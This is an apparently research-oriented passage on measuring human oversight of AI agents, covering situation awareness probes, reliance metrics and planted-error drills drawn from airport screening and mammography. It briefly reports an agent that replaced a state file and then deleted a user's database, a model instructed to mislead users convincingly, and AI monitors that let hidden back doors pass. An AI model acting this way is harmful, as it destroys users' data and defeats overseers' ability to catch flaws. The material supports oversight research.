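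An exercise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* shows the kind of strain the scales could measure. Faas and colleagues gave 12 people, in four groups of three, 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues ran the exercise to learn what people want from an interface, so it does not show whether the frustrated participants caught fewer grading errors than the others.

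### Situation awareness: freezing the task

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) illustrates the three levels with a pilot approaching high ground. The pilot sees the terrain (level 1), recognises that it is hazardous (level 2), and works out when the aircraft would hit it and when to turn (level 3).

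Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests all three levels of situation awareness with questions that have right answers. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant about the situation at that instant. The questions are based on a prior analysis of what a person needs to know to do the job. The experimenter asks a random selection of them at each stop, because people who know the questions in advance shift their attention to what will be asked and neglect other things. Endsley advises against stopping the simulation in the first three to five minutes, when participants are still building a picture of the situation, and against stopping it twice within a minute.

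The experimenter scores the answers by comparing them with the simulator's record. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance, such as within 10 miles an hour of the true ground speed, and an unanswered question counts as wrong. If the computer can't determine the correct answer, an expert with full information supplies it. The result is the percentage of correct answers for each question or each level.

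Endsley developed the technique mostly in fighter simulators. To test whether the stops disturb performance, she had six former military pilots fly 90 simulated missions. The pilots expected no stop in a third of the missions, expected a stop that never came in another third, and had a two-minute stop in the rest. The numbers of enemy aircraft shot down and of their own aircraft lost did not differ significantly among the three conditions. With only six pilots, the test could have missed a modest effect.

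Much more evidence has accumulated since. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, identifies 38 instruments and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. These percentages are probably too high, because they take the researchers' expectations as the standard and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. They also come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who developed SAGAT. There is less evidence that SAGAT is reliable. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

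An independent comparison also favours the freeze technique. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, measured awareness in a military planning task with a freeze technique, a self-rating questionnaire and an interview. Only the freeze scores correlated significantly with performance, and no two of the three methods correlated significantly with each other. Readers therefore need to know which instrument produced a "situation awareness" score to understand what it measured. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, note that operational tests of military equipment have no single standard method for measuring situation awareness, so programmes handle it differently and sometimes poorly.

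The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, a descendant of SAGAT developed for nuclear power plants, fits oversight especially well. Operators report whether a quantity such as a water level has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or will do so in the next few minutes. Reporting a change counts as a hit if the level has changed and a false alarm if it has not, so researchers can calculate sensitivity for awareness as they do for error detection. In one of the development studies, a licensed crew scored significantly better than unlicensed staff.

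### Questions for the supervisor of three coding agents

Suppose a programmer supervises three AI agents working on an online shop. Agent A is repairing a payment fault, agent B is updating the database software and agent C is writing tests. A SAGAT session could include questions like these.

| Level | Question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which parts of the code has agent B changed since your last instruction? | The version control system's list of changes between the two times |
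| 1 | Which agent's most recent test run failed? | The test log |
| 1 | Which agent is waiting for permission, and to do what? | The queue of permission requests at the freeze |
| 2 | Which goal does agent A's current change serve? | The assigned task, and an expert who has read the change |
| 2 | Would agent C's current command affect the test system or the live shop? | The settings and credentials loaded at the freeze |
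| 2 | Do the changes of any two agents conflict? | A trial merge of their work in a separate copy |
| 3 | What will agent B do next: edit, test, install, delete or ask? | Its first recorded action after the restart |
| 3 | If nobody steps in, which agent will first do something irreversible? | Copies of all three agents, run on from the freeze in an isolated system |

The correct answers to level 1 questions come from the logs. At level 2, the agent's own explanation of its goal cannot serve as ground truth, because it may be wrong and is part of what the supervisor has to judge. Level 3 answers are harder to fix because an agent restarted from the same point may act differently each time. The experimenter can run ten copies from the saved state. If eight of them run the tests and two edit a file, "test" is the best available answer, and even a perfectly informed supervisor would be right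 only about 80 per cent of the time.

Such a test needs many sessions. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per question were adequate for each design she compared. If the experimenter asks six questions from a list of 18 at each of three stops, each question comes up about once per session. Ten supervisors would each need three to six sessions with each interface. Even then, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 independent answers and about 12 points with 60.

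Questions like these could have located the failure when Alexey Grigorev let an agent delete his database. The relevant level 1 question, just before he approved the command, was which website the current state file described. He would probably have named the new one, since he had not noticed that the agent had replaced the file. His reasoning about the command was sound for the situation he thought he was in. A display of the state file's contents would have helped him more than training to think harder about commands.

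### What breaks when the work is text or runs in parallel

Unlike a pilot's situation, a finished report doesn't change while someone reads it, so blanking the screen halfway through would test the reader's memory for something she could look up. Endsley also confines situation awareness to the changing parts of a situation. In Uhlarik and Comerford's example, an air traffic controller's situation awareness includes where the aircraft are now but not the number of airports in the sector, which is fixed. For a reviewer of single outputs, the closest substitute is to ask her, after she has decided, what the output claims, what evidence supports it and what would happen if it were wrong. This measures comprehension of a document, so SAGAT's validation record does not apply to it.

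Agents do work in a changing situation, but it is hard to freeze because the experimenter has to suspend all of them at once, including any that are waiting for a reply from a remote service, and save the state of each. Salmon and colleagues make a similar point about military and industrial teams, whose real work nobody can freeze and whose members may be far apart. Simulation solves this problem but is less realistic. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for some systems of several interacting agents. If supervisors who were trying their best scored close to chance on SAGAT, that would be evidence that such oversight is infeasible.

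The supervisor may also never have seen the work in question. An agent can change 40 files and report the result in two sentences. If the supervisor then cannot say which files changed, a log of what appeared on the screen can help the experimenter determine whether that information was never displayed, was in a window the supervisor did not open, or was visible. Correct answers need the same scrutiny, because a supervisor can answer correctly by repeating the agent's summary if it is accurate.

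### Questions during the task

Real-time probes do not require freezing the task. The best known is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed for air traffic controllers. As Salmon and colleagues describe it, the experimenter telephones the controller during the task and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the telephone indicates workload, and the time taken to answer the question correctly indicates situation awareness. The displays stay on, so a controller who does not remember the altitudes but knows where to find them still does well.

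This suits AI review, where much of the skill is knowing where to look. The software could display a message offering the supervisor a question, then record how long she takes to accept it and how long she then takes to answer correctly. The question might be which of two agents has worked on the payment code or, for a reviewer reading a medical summary, which test result supports the diagnosis. Wrong answers need a separate count, because otherwise someone who guesses quickly and is occasionally right will look well informed.

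SPAM has a weaker record than SAGAT. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, SPAM detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of studies. It worsened performance or workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies of SAGAT found such an effect. SPAM scores also correlate with workload. Because people can put off a question until a quiet moment, SPAM tends to miss the busy periods when awareness is most likely to fail.

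Probes are especially risky in tests of error detection, because a supervisor who is asked about the payment code will look at it and may find an error she would otherwise have missed. As a precaution, Endsley suggests running half of the trials without stops. Comparing trials with and without stops would also show whether probes alter the catch rate.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

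Trust is a willingness to depend on something that could fail. The usual questionnaire for trust in machines is a 12-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They developed it by having participants rate words that people associate with trust and distrust, then grouping the words statistically. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust (e.g. that the system is dependable) and five express distrust (e.g. that it is deceptive). To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that 2 becomes 6, and average all 12.

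The scale was developed from how people use words, without testing whether high scorers follow a machine's advice more often. The distrust statements also come first in the published order, which may influence later answers. Some of the wording is awkward for AI review, since a programmer may find an agent dependable for writing tests but dangerous for changing databases. It would help to ask about one type of output at a time, and to include a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of the next 100 outputs will be correct.

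Reliance is what people do with an output. Students in Skitka's flight task underestimated how often the automated aid was right, yet followed most of its wrong advice. Their answers to a trust questionnaire might have suggested that they were sceptical of the aid, even though they relied on it.

To measure reliance, researchers record a person's judgement before and after the AI output appears. For numerical judgements, a common measure is the weight of advice:

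weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (AI's judgement − initial judgement)

If a teacher gives an essay 50 points, the AI gives it 70 and the teacher settles on 60, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its judgement entirely. The weight is undefined when the two agree from the start, and it doesn't show whether changing the score was wise, which depends on who was right.

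With ground truth, a researcher can separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. The informative cases are those in which only the reviewer or only the AI was right at first. In an invented example, each reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 88 of 140 such cases.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrong, AI right (100 cases): switches to the AI's answer | 70 | 63 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong (40 cases): switches to the AI's answer | 18 | 25 |
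| Correct final answers | 92 | 78 |

Reviewer 2 switches about 63 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. Reviewer 1 relies on the AI just as often but more selectively. Gaube and colleagues call this selective reliance appropriate reliance, and synergy, their most demanding aim of oversight, requires it. The total number of switches doesn't show how selective a reviewer is, much as an override rate doesn't show whether reviewers override the right outputs.

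Changed answers can also understate what people notice. In Dong and colleagues' teaching-video experiment, which used this before-and-after design, a researcher who looked only at revisions, and not at agreement ratings, would have wrongly concluded that the experts barely noticed the planted errors.

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output may make them look more independent than they are. Reviewers who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it and something to compare the AI's answer with, whereas most reviewers at work see the AI output first. This design is also impractical when the output is 500 lines of code that the reviewer would need a day to write. In that case, researchers have to measure reliance by how often reviewers approve flawed and sound outputs, which is equivalent to measuring the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

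### Eye movements and other bodily signals

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, without interrupting the work. In AI review, its most direct use would be to classify the errors that reviewers miss. A reviewer who approved a flawed contract without ever looking at the flawed clause failed to find the evidence, while one who read the clause three times before approving it failed to recognise the flaw. Records of scrolling and opened files provide similar but cruder information at almost no cost.

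Eye tracking records where people look, which is at most the first level of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a review in which ten studies compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. Measures under conscious control, such as how long people dwell on something, correlated with awareness, but blinking and pupil size did not. In some of the studies without a correlation, eye movements were more closely associated with performance than awareness scores were, so eye tracking may provide information that the questions don't. However, eye movements also vary with workload, emotion and lighting, and eye trackers are uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

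Fewer studies have tested brain and heart recordings. All three that used electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, found correlations with probe scores. Two of the three that compared heart rate with SAGAT scores also found a correlation. But heart rate takes time to settle and also varies with workload, so a supervisor's raised pulse might mean she is well informed, overloaded or both.

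### When scores and performance move apart

Workload and performance do not always correspond. Hart points out that people may perform well on a difficult task while under unacceptable strain, and that watching for rare events can look undemanding yet produce very high workload through boredom. Much of AI oversight resembles the second case. A manager who sees someone supervising three quiet agents may assume she can take on three more, when her workload may already be high.

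A low workload score can be just as misleading. According to Hart and Staveland, people who feel overloaded may drop parts of the task, respond hastily or settle for a lower standard, which reduces the workload they experience. A reviewer who has stopped reading closely may honestly report little effort and time pressure. Her scores would look like those of someone with an easy job, and the difference would show only in the catch rate.

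Workload ratings sometimes change little when performance changes a lot. In one experiment that Hart and Staveland cite, making a tracking task harder had a highly significant effect on performance but accounted for only 9 per cent of the variance in an early weighted workload score and 6 per cent in scores from a rival questionnaire.

Confidence is an even poorer guide. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, the most popular self-rating of situation awareness, people rate ten aspects of a situation, such as its complexity and their spare mental capacity, from 1 to 7 after the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most comparisons found no significant correlation between these ratings and probe scores. People who succeed at a task tend to rate their awareness highly even when they knew little about what was going on. In one study, higher self-ratings went with greater confidence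 in answers and lower accuracy. A reviewer who seldom learns which of her approvals were wrong can easily develop this kind of confidence, so a reviewer's report that she feels in control is almost no evidence that she is.

### The dispute over validity

Critics of these instruments doubt that they measure anything definite. Hart and Staveland concede that there is no objective standard of "actual" workload to check a rating against. The six scales often correlate with one another. Hart takes this as a sign that they share an underlying subject, but it could also mean that one question would be enough, and *Investigating the Task Load* cites a similar suggestion. There is also no accepted "redline", a score above which workload is too high, and in 2006 Hart thought a general one was a long way off. An organisation therefore cannot show that its reviewers' workload is manageable by reporting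 an average score of, say, 45.

Researchers also disagree about what situation awareness is. Uhlarik and Comerford mention a journal issue in which each of nine articles defined it differently. Some researchers use the term for the knowledge a person has at a given moment, others use it for the process of acquiring that knowledge, and some doubt that situation awareness is a distinct thing. Hart found that awareness and workload rose together in some studies, that one rose as the other fell in others, and that some studies showed no relation.

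The critics' most practical question is whether the scores predict performance. Uhlarik and Comerford observe that mental demand does not predict it consistently. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) raised the same doubt about situation awareness and used meta-analysis to examine how well its measures capture what underlies performance. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. That is enough to take the instruments seriously but far too little for them to replace a catch rate, since even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. The association also comes from complex systems in general, and the groups that *Measuring Situation Awareness* mentions include pilots, nurses, drivers and plant operators.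 Researchers would have to test whether it holds for people who check AI-written text or code by giving them flawed outputs and counting how many each person catches.

The best defence of these scores is that they are meant to help explain performance, and for that purpose the separate scales and questions matter more than any total. Hart considers NASA-TLX's ability to pinpoint the source of a problem one of its lasting strengths. Suppose four teams of reviewers each catch 44 per cent of flawed outputs.

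| Other findings | Likely reason for the misses | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| High temporal demand, flawed passages left unread | Too little time | Fewer outputs per hour |
| Low temporal demand, wrong answers about facts the screen did not show | No access to the evidence | Show the underlying work |
| Low temporal demand, wrong answers about facts in plain view | Poor layout or wandering attention | Rearrange the display, shorten shifts |
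| Correct answers to probes, but frequent switches to the AI's wrong judgement | Excessive reliance | Record the reviewer's own judgement first |

Each explanation for missed errors is a hypothesis until a team tests it by changing how the reviewers work. For example, a team might halve the number of outputs reviewed per hour. If the reviewers' temporal demand score then falls from 80 to 45 but their catch rate stays at 44 per cent, they were under time pressure, but that was not why they missed the errors.

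## Errors planted in real work

A test like this needs a catch rate, but ordinary work usually contains too few known flaws to measure one. Airport screening has the same problem because bombs are rare, so for at least two decades airports have planted images of weapons in the X-rays of passengers' bags. One airport logged more than a million of these images in four years.

### Threat image projection

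In threat image projection, an X-ray machine stores a library of images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. As a passenger's bag goes through, the software sometimes merges one of these images into the X-ray at a random position, so that the bag appears to contain a weapon. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system shows her at once whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the X-ray again without it, since the bag may also hold something real. If it wasn't, she or a colleague searches the bag by hand or tests it for explosives. A screener who fails to respond to a planted image in time sees a message that she has missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The system logs each planted image as a hit or a miss under the screener's login.

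The planted images also serve as practice. Most screeners never see a real bomb, so without the images they would have no feedback and little reason to expect a threat. Under European Union rules, a screener whose score falls below a set threshold has to retrain. Some airports also pay bonuses or impose penalties based on the score.

Governments treat the technique as routine. The US Transportation Security Administration described its daily use years ago on its page *Threat Image Projection*, and Britain's Department for Transport, in *Threat image projection library software*, lists the library approved for British machines. European aviation authorities endorsed two new guidance documents on the technique in October 2025, according to ECAC's *Review of key security initiatives* (2025).

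### How many planted images make a reliable score

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed the records of one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The records cover 1,199,838 planted threat images and 728 screeners. The threat image projection software planted an image in 2.9 per cent of bags.

The researchers first examined the score's reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than luck. Luck affects the scores because one screener may get a pistol in an empty tray and another a bomb behind a laptop. The researchers split each screener's planted images into two random halves, calculated a catch rate for each half, and correlated the two rates across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

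Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. Let T be the variance due to real differences between screeners and E the variance due to luck, so that reliability is r = T/(T + E). A test k times as long leaves T unchanged but averages out some of the luck, which reduces E to E/k. The new reliability is T/(T + E/k), which simplifies to

r(k) = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

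In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. To reach 0.9, the test must be 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) / [0.7 × (1 − 0.9)], or about 3.86, times as long. Multiplying 93 by 3.86 gives 359 images, close to the 357 that Buser and colleagues calculated from unrounded figures. They also checked the formula by drawing samples of different sizes from the data, and the observed reliabilities followed the predicted curve.

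| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about individuals | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about individuals | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 planted images per half-year. In the eighth half-year, 82 per cent of screeners had seen too few to measure their performance with a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. Although the airport planted over a million images, it therefore could not always distinguish better screeners from worse ones well enough to decide who should retrain.

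The number of images needed rose because the screeners became more alike. Their average catch rate climbed to around 90 per cent, which left little room for differences, so T shrank faster than E. Individual scores became more precise because E also shrank. Low reliability is therefore a problem only when ranking a team's members, and is acceptable when estimating how many flaws the whole team misses.

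### Planted weapons and real ones

A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer graphics. To test for this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry real prohibited items through security. They used 1,184 tests in which the item was in a bag (elsewhere they say 1,194). For each test, they took the screener's catch rate on planted images within six months of it.

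Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the planted-image score multiplied the odds of finding it by 1.46 according to the results table, or 1.48 according to the text. If a screener with an average score finds 79 per cent of items, an odds ratio of 1.46 implies that a screener one standard deviation above the average would find about 85 per cent, and a screener one standard deviation below it about 72 per cent.

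This is good evidence that the score is related to finding real weapons, and it is stronger than the earlier evidence. Buser and colleagues cite a previous study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. But the difficulty of the covert test mattered much more than the screener's score. The odds of finding the item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest.

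Screeners also caught planted images more often than real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 per cent on planted images should not be expected to catch 90 per cent of real threats. The score can be used to compare screeners or track a team's progress, but it overstates the share of real threats caught. The 79 per cent figure is also not the true catch rate for terrorists' weapons, because the airport's own staff chose the items and where to hide them.

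### Why planted images are too easy

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. About 24 per cent of the images showed a visible artefact, such as a bomb that passed through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. In 26 per cent the scene was implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. Altogether, 34 per cent had at least one of these faults. The rate was 65 per cent when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when the weapon was in a bag.

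The artefacts account for little of the high scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers gave the 600 images to 83 other screeners, with and without the weapons. An odd angle raised a weapon's detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points, while passing through another object did not raise it. About one image in six had the odd angle, so removing this artefact would lower the overall catch rate by only about one point. Leaving out the images with sparsely packed bags lowered it by about ten points. If AI review is similar, planting errors in short, simple outputs will inflate the catch rate more than a slightly clumsy edit will.

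Familiarity with the images may also have raised catch rates. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every item shown from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images a year, but a screener who saw 345 of them every six months was bound to see the same weapons again. Buser and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise in catch rates came from skill and how much from memory.

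Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual screeners' catch rates are less reliable when the planted images are too easy. Among 333 screeners of cabin bags, most of whom caught nearly everything, the catch rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of hold luggage, who worked with a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

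Another advantage of the hold-luggage system was that it could measure the real false alarm rate. Its screeners never see the passengers, so the software can show them complete X-rays of bags that are not there. Half of these images contained no bomb, so any alarm on them was false. In the cabin system, a screener who presses the button when nothing is planted may have made a mistake or may have found a real bottle of water. The software can't distinguish the two, so Buser and colleagues had to leave false alarms out of their analysis.

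In an earlier paper, *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, Hofer and Schwaninger cast some doubt on d′ as a measure of screening. The confidence ratings of 62 screeners did not fit the two bell curves that d′ assumes, so the researchers recommend reporting a second measure with it:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

The formula applies when the catch rate, H, is at least as high as the false alarm rate, F. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A catch rate of 80 per cent with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent gives 0.91. The calculation does not assume normal distributions, although the score still depends somewhat on how readily a person flags something as an error.

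### Cancers planted in a hospital's queue

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Jeremy Wolfe describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They missed about 20 per cent of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40 per cent of the same weapons when only 2 per cent did.

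Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in real work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms to a hospital's normal screening queue, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which mammograms were planted. None reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

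| | Share of mammograms with cancer | Missed cancers | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in normal work | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Experimental session | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the error rates. Most of the fall in misses came with a lower threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, as the theory predicts, though sensitivity also seems to have been higher. These values are rough because there were only 50 cancers, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. The two settings also differed in ways other than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

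Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session. A hospital that tested its radiologists only in such sessions would have concluded that they miss about one cancer in eight, when in daily work they missed nearly one in three. This gap is the main reason to plant errors in real work despite the trouble it causes.

### A protocol for AI review

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts mistakes into the AI's output and checks whether the user rejects them. The paper covers how to choose the mistakes, the risks, and what to do afterwards, but reports no trial. Experience from airports and the mammography study can fill in much of what the proposal leaves out. For example, a company's programmers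 might review software changes that an AI agent has written.

The company first needs a supply of errors, and the best source is the agent's own past mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI developers record the defects found in AI-written work, with their severity and how long each took to discover. A defect that got through review and surfaced three months later is ideal. Evans and colleagues similarly included mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal one or two years before the cancer was detected. If the log contains too few defects, the company can instruct a model to make mistakes. Hunter and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, and it then gave a wrong diagnosis for a heart sound that it normally identified correctly.

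The planted errors should be of the same types as the real ones, in the same proportions. If a third of the logged defects are missing checks, a third of the planted ones should be too. Omissions are easy to neglect because inserting a mistake is more natural than removing something. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were passages that Litvak had deleted. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better than they were, and the same could be true of people.

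Matching the difficulty of real errors is harder, and the right difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate nears 90 per cent. That is sensible for ranking screeners, but a company that wants to know how many real errors go uncaught needs planted errors with the same mix of difficulty as real ones, including easy ones. It can test each planted error on programmers from another team and compare the results with how long similar real defects went unnoticed. It should also place the errors in code changes of realistic length.

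The software then inserts errors at random times, never in two consecutive changes, and at a low rate, say 2 per cent of changes. To measure false alarms, someone independent has to check a random sample of the changes without planted errors, both flagged and accepted, because a programmer who flags one may have found a real error.

Reviewers should know that some changes contain planted errors, but not which ones. A planted change therefore needs an ordinary author name, time stamp and description, and whoever prepares it should not review it. The company can test the blinding by occasionally asking reviewers to guess which of the day's changes were planted. If their guesses about the planted changes they caught are right much more often than they would be by chance, they may be recognising the tests rather than the errors.

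The reviewer can get feedback as soon as she has decided, which gives her practice she would otherwise not get. But Buser and colleagues mention the risk that a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. When a reviewer flags a change with no planted error, the message should therefore say only that this was not a test and that the concern needs investigating.

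Above all, a planted error must not take effect. The review tool can keep the flawed change in a separate copy of the code and block it from the live product whatever the reviewer decides. It can also intercept an agent's flawed command after the reviewer approves it and before it runs. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from the official reports, so no real patient could receive a false result. Hunter and colleagues recommend letting doctors suspend the drills in emergencies, and they would never run one in live nuclear command, where even a brief deception is too dangerous. Oversight of irreversible or very urgent work should be tested in a simulator instead.

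The radiologists gave written consent, and the screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them. Employees who discover secret tests may feel tricked, and Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could make staff anxious, make them too suspicious of sound advice, or lead them to switch to unmonitored AI tools to escape the drills. They suggest debriefing people after each drill and at first giving those who fail only a warning. Based on the reliability figures, a reviewer's personal score is also too uncertain to justify a penalty until she has been tested on a few hundred planted errors.

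### How long it takes to meet 100 planted errors

Suppose a programmer reviews 40 changes a day and 2 per cent of them contain a planted error. She will see her hundredth planted error after about 100/0.02 = 5,000 changes, which takes 125 working days, or about six months. Because the software plants errors at random, the number of changes needed varies, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.98)/0.02, or about 495 changes (12 working days). Most reviewers would therefore reach 100 planted errors after between 100 and 150 working days.

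If she catches 80 of the 100, her catch rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about eight points. A colleague who reviews only ten long changes a day would need 500 working days, about two years, to reach the same precision. By then the company would probably have replaced the AI agent several times, so the result would be an average over systems that make different mistakes.

Pooling the programmers' results makes this manageable. Ten programmers who each review 40 changes a day will together see 100 planted errors in two and a half weeks, and 300 in under eight weeks. This gives the team's catch rate, which the company needs to estimate how many flaws get through. Ranking the programmers would take far longer. If they differed as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, each would have to see 357 planted errors for a reliability of 0.9. That would require reviewing 17,850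 changes, which takes nearly two years at 40 a day.

### Does planting change what it measures?

Planting errors makes flaws more common, and the prevalence effect suggests that this alone will make reviewers catch a larger share of them. How much larger depends on how common real flaws are. If 1 per cent of the agent's changes are flawed and the company plants errors in another 2 per cent, flaws become three times as common. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would respond by lowering her criterion by about ln(3)/2, or 0.55. If she had been catching 60 per cent of flaws, she would now catch about 79 per cent, though she would be no better at telling flawed changes from sound ones. Real reviewers may adjust less, but the catch rate measured with planted errors could still be well above the rate before planting began.

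One way to limit the effect of planting errors is to plant very few. Evans and colleagues raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent, which they considered too small a change to matter. Planting fewer errors takes more time, because halving the rate doubles the number of changes a reviewer has to read to encounter the same number of planted errors. A company can also test for the effect by planting errors in 0.5 per cent of changes for some teams and 4 per cent for others. If both groups catch the same share, the effect is probably small. If they don't, the difference shows roughly how much to lower the measured catch rate.

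Airports never stop planting images of weapons, partly because planting makes weapons less rare and so easier to find. When planting is permanent, the higher base rate is part of normal working conditions, so the measured catch rate applies to those conditions. It would be a mistake to plant errors for three months, report the catch rate, and then stop. I see no fault in the airports' reasoning about vigilance, but permanent planting doesn't make planted errors as hard to catch as real ones.

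### Would anyone plant the right errors?

People can plant only errors that they can imagine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the mistakes of AI systems may not resemble human ones, and that reviewers may struggle to recognise them. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the flaws that remain would tend to be ones that people overlook. A reviewer who catches nine in ten planted errors could therefore still miss nearly all the errors that AI systems make.

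Using the system's own past mistakes only partly answers this objection, because a log contains only the errors that people have found. Of these, the ones that took longest to find are probably most like the errors still hidden. A company can also commission a second, harder test, as airports do with covert tests. It might ask a strong model or an outside team to hide flaws using any method, then compare the reviewers' catch rate with their rate on the routine planted errors. At Buser's airport, such a comparison showed a gap of roughly ten points. If the gap were much larger in AI review, the routine score would be a poor estimate of real performance.

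Tests with planted errors give the strongest evidence when reviewers do badly. Reviewers who miss half of a set of fairly obvious flaws are unlikely to do better on subtle ones. A good result shows only that reviewers can catch errors like the planted ones, and it becomes weaker evidence as the AI system improves and starts to make new kinds of mistakes.

### Planting errors outside airports

Many companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks on them, and Hunter and colleagues regard these phishing simulations as the closest model for reliance drills. Data-labelling firms commonly mix items with known answers into their workers' queues. In medicine, Evans and colleagues thought their method could become a routine audit, but creating the fictitious patients took them a good deal of improvised work. Experiments with AI outputs have mostly planted errors in sessions set up for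 the purpose, as in the teaching-video study and in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people who approved an agent's actions. Such sessions can't show how reviewers behave in their everyday work.

Recent proposals would plant errors in the daily work of AI oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that write and test software, recommends tracking over time what share of planted faults reviewers catch, as a sign of vigilance. It also recommends periodically measuring how many they catch without AI help, as a sign of competence.

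*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws earlier, before AI monitors check the work. Such monitors already do most of the checking of AI research work inside these companies and pass suspicious cases to people. The proposed measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that neither the monitors nor the staff identify in controlled tests. This share can differ greatly from the reviewers' own catch rate. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws in its agents' work. The monitors pass 80 to reviewers, who recognise 60, and staff find two of the other 20 on their own. The reviewers caught 75 per cent of the flaws they were sent, but 38 per cent of all the planted flaws went unidentified.

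## Experiments with doctors who review AI advice

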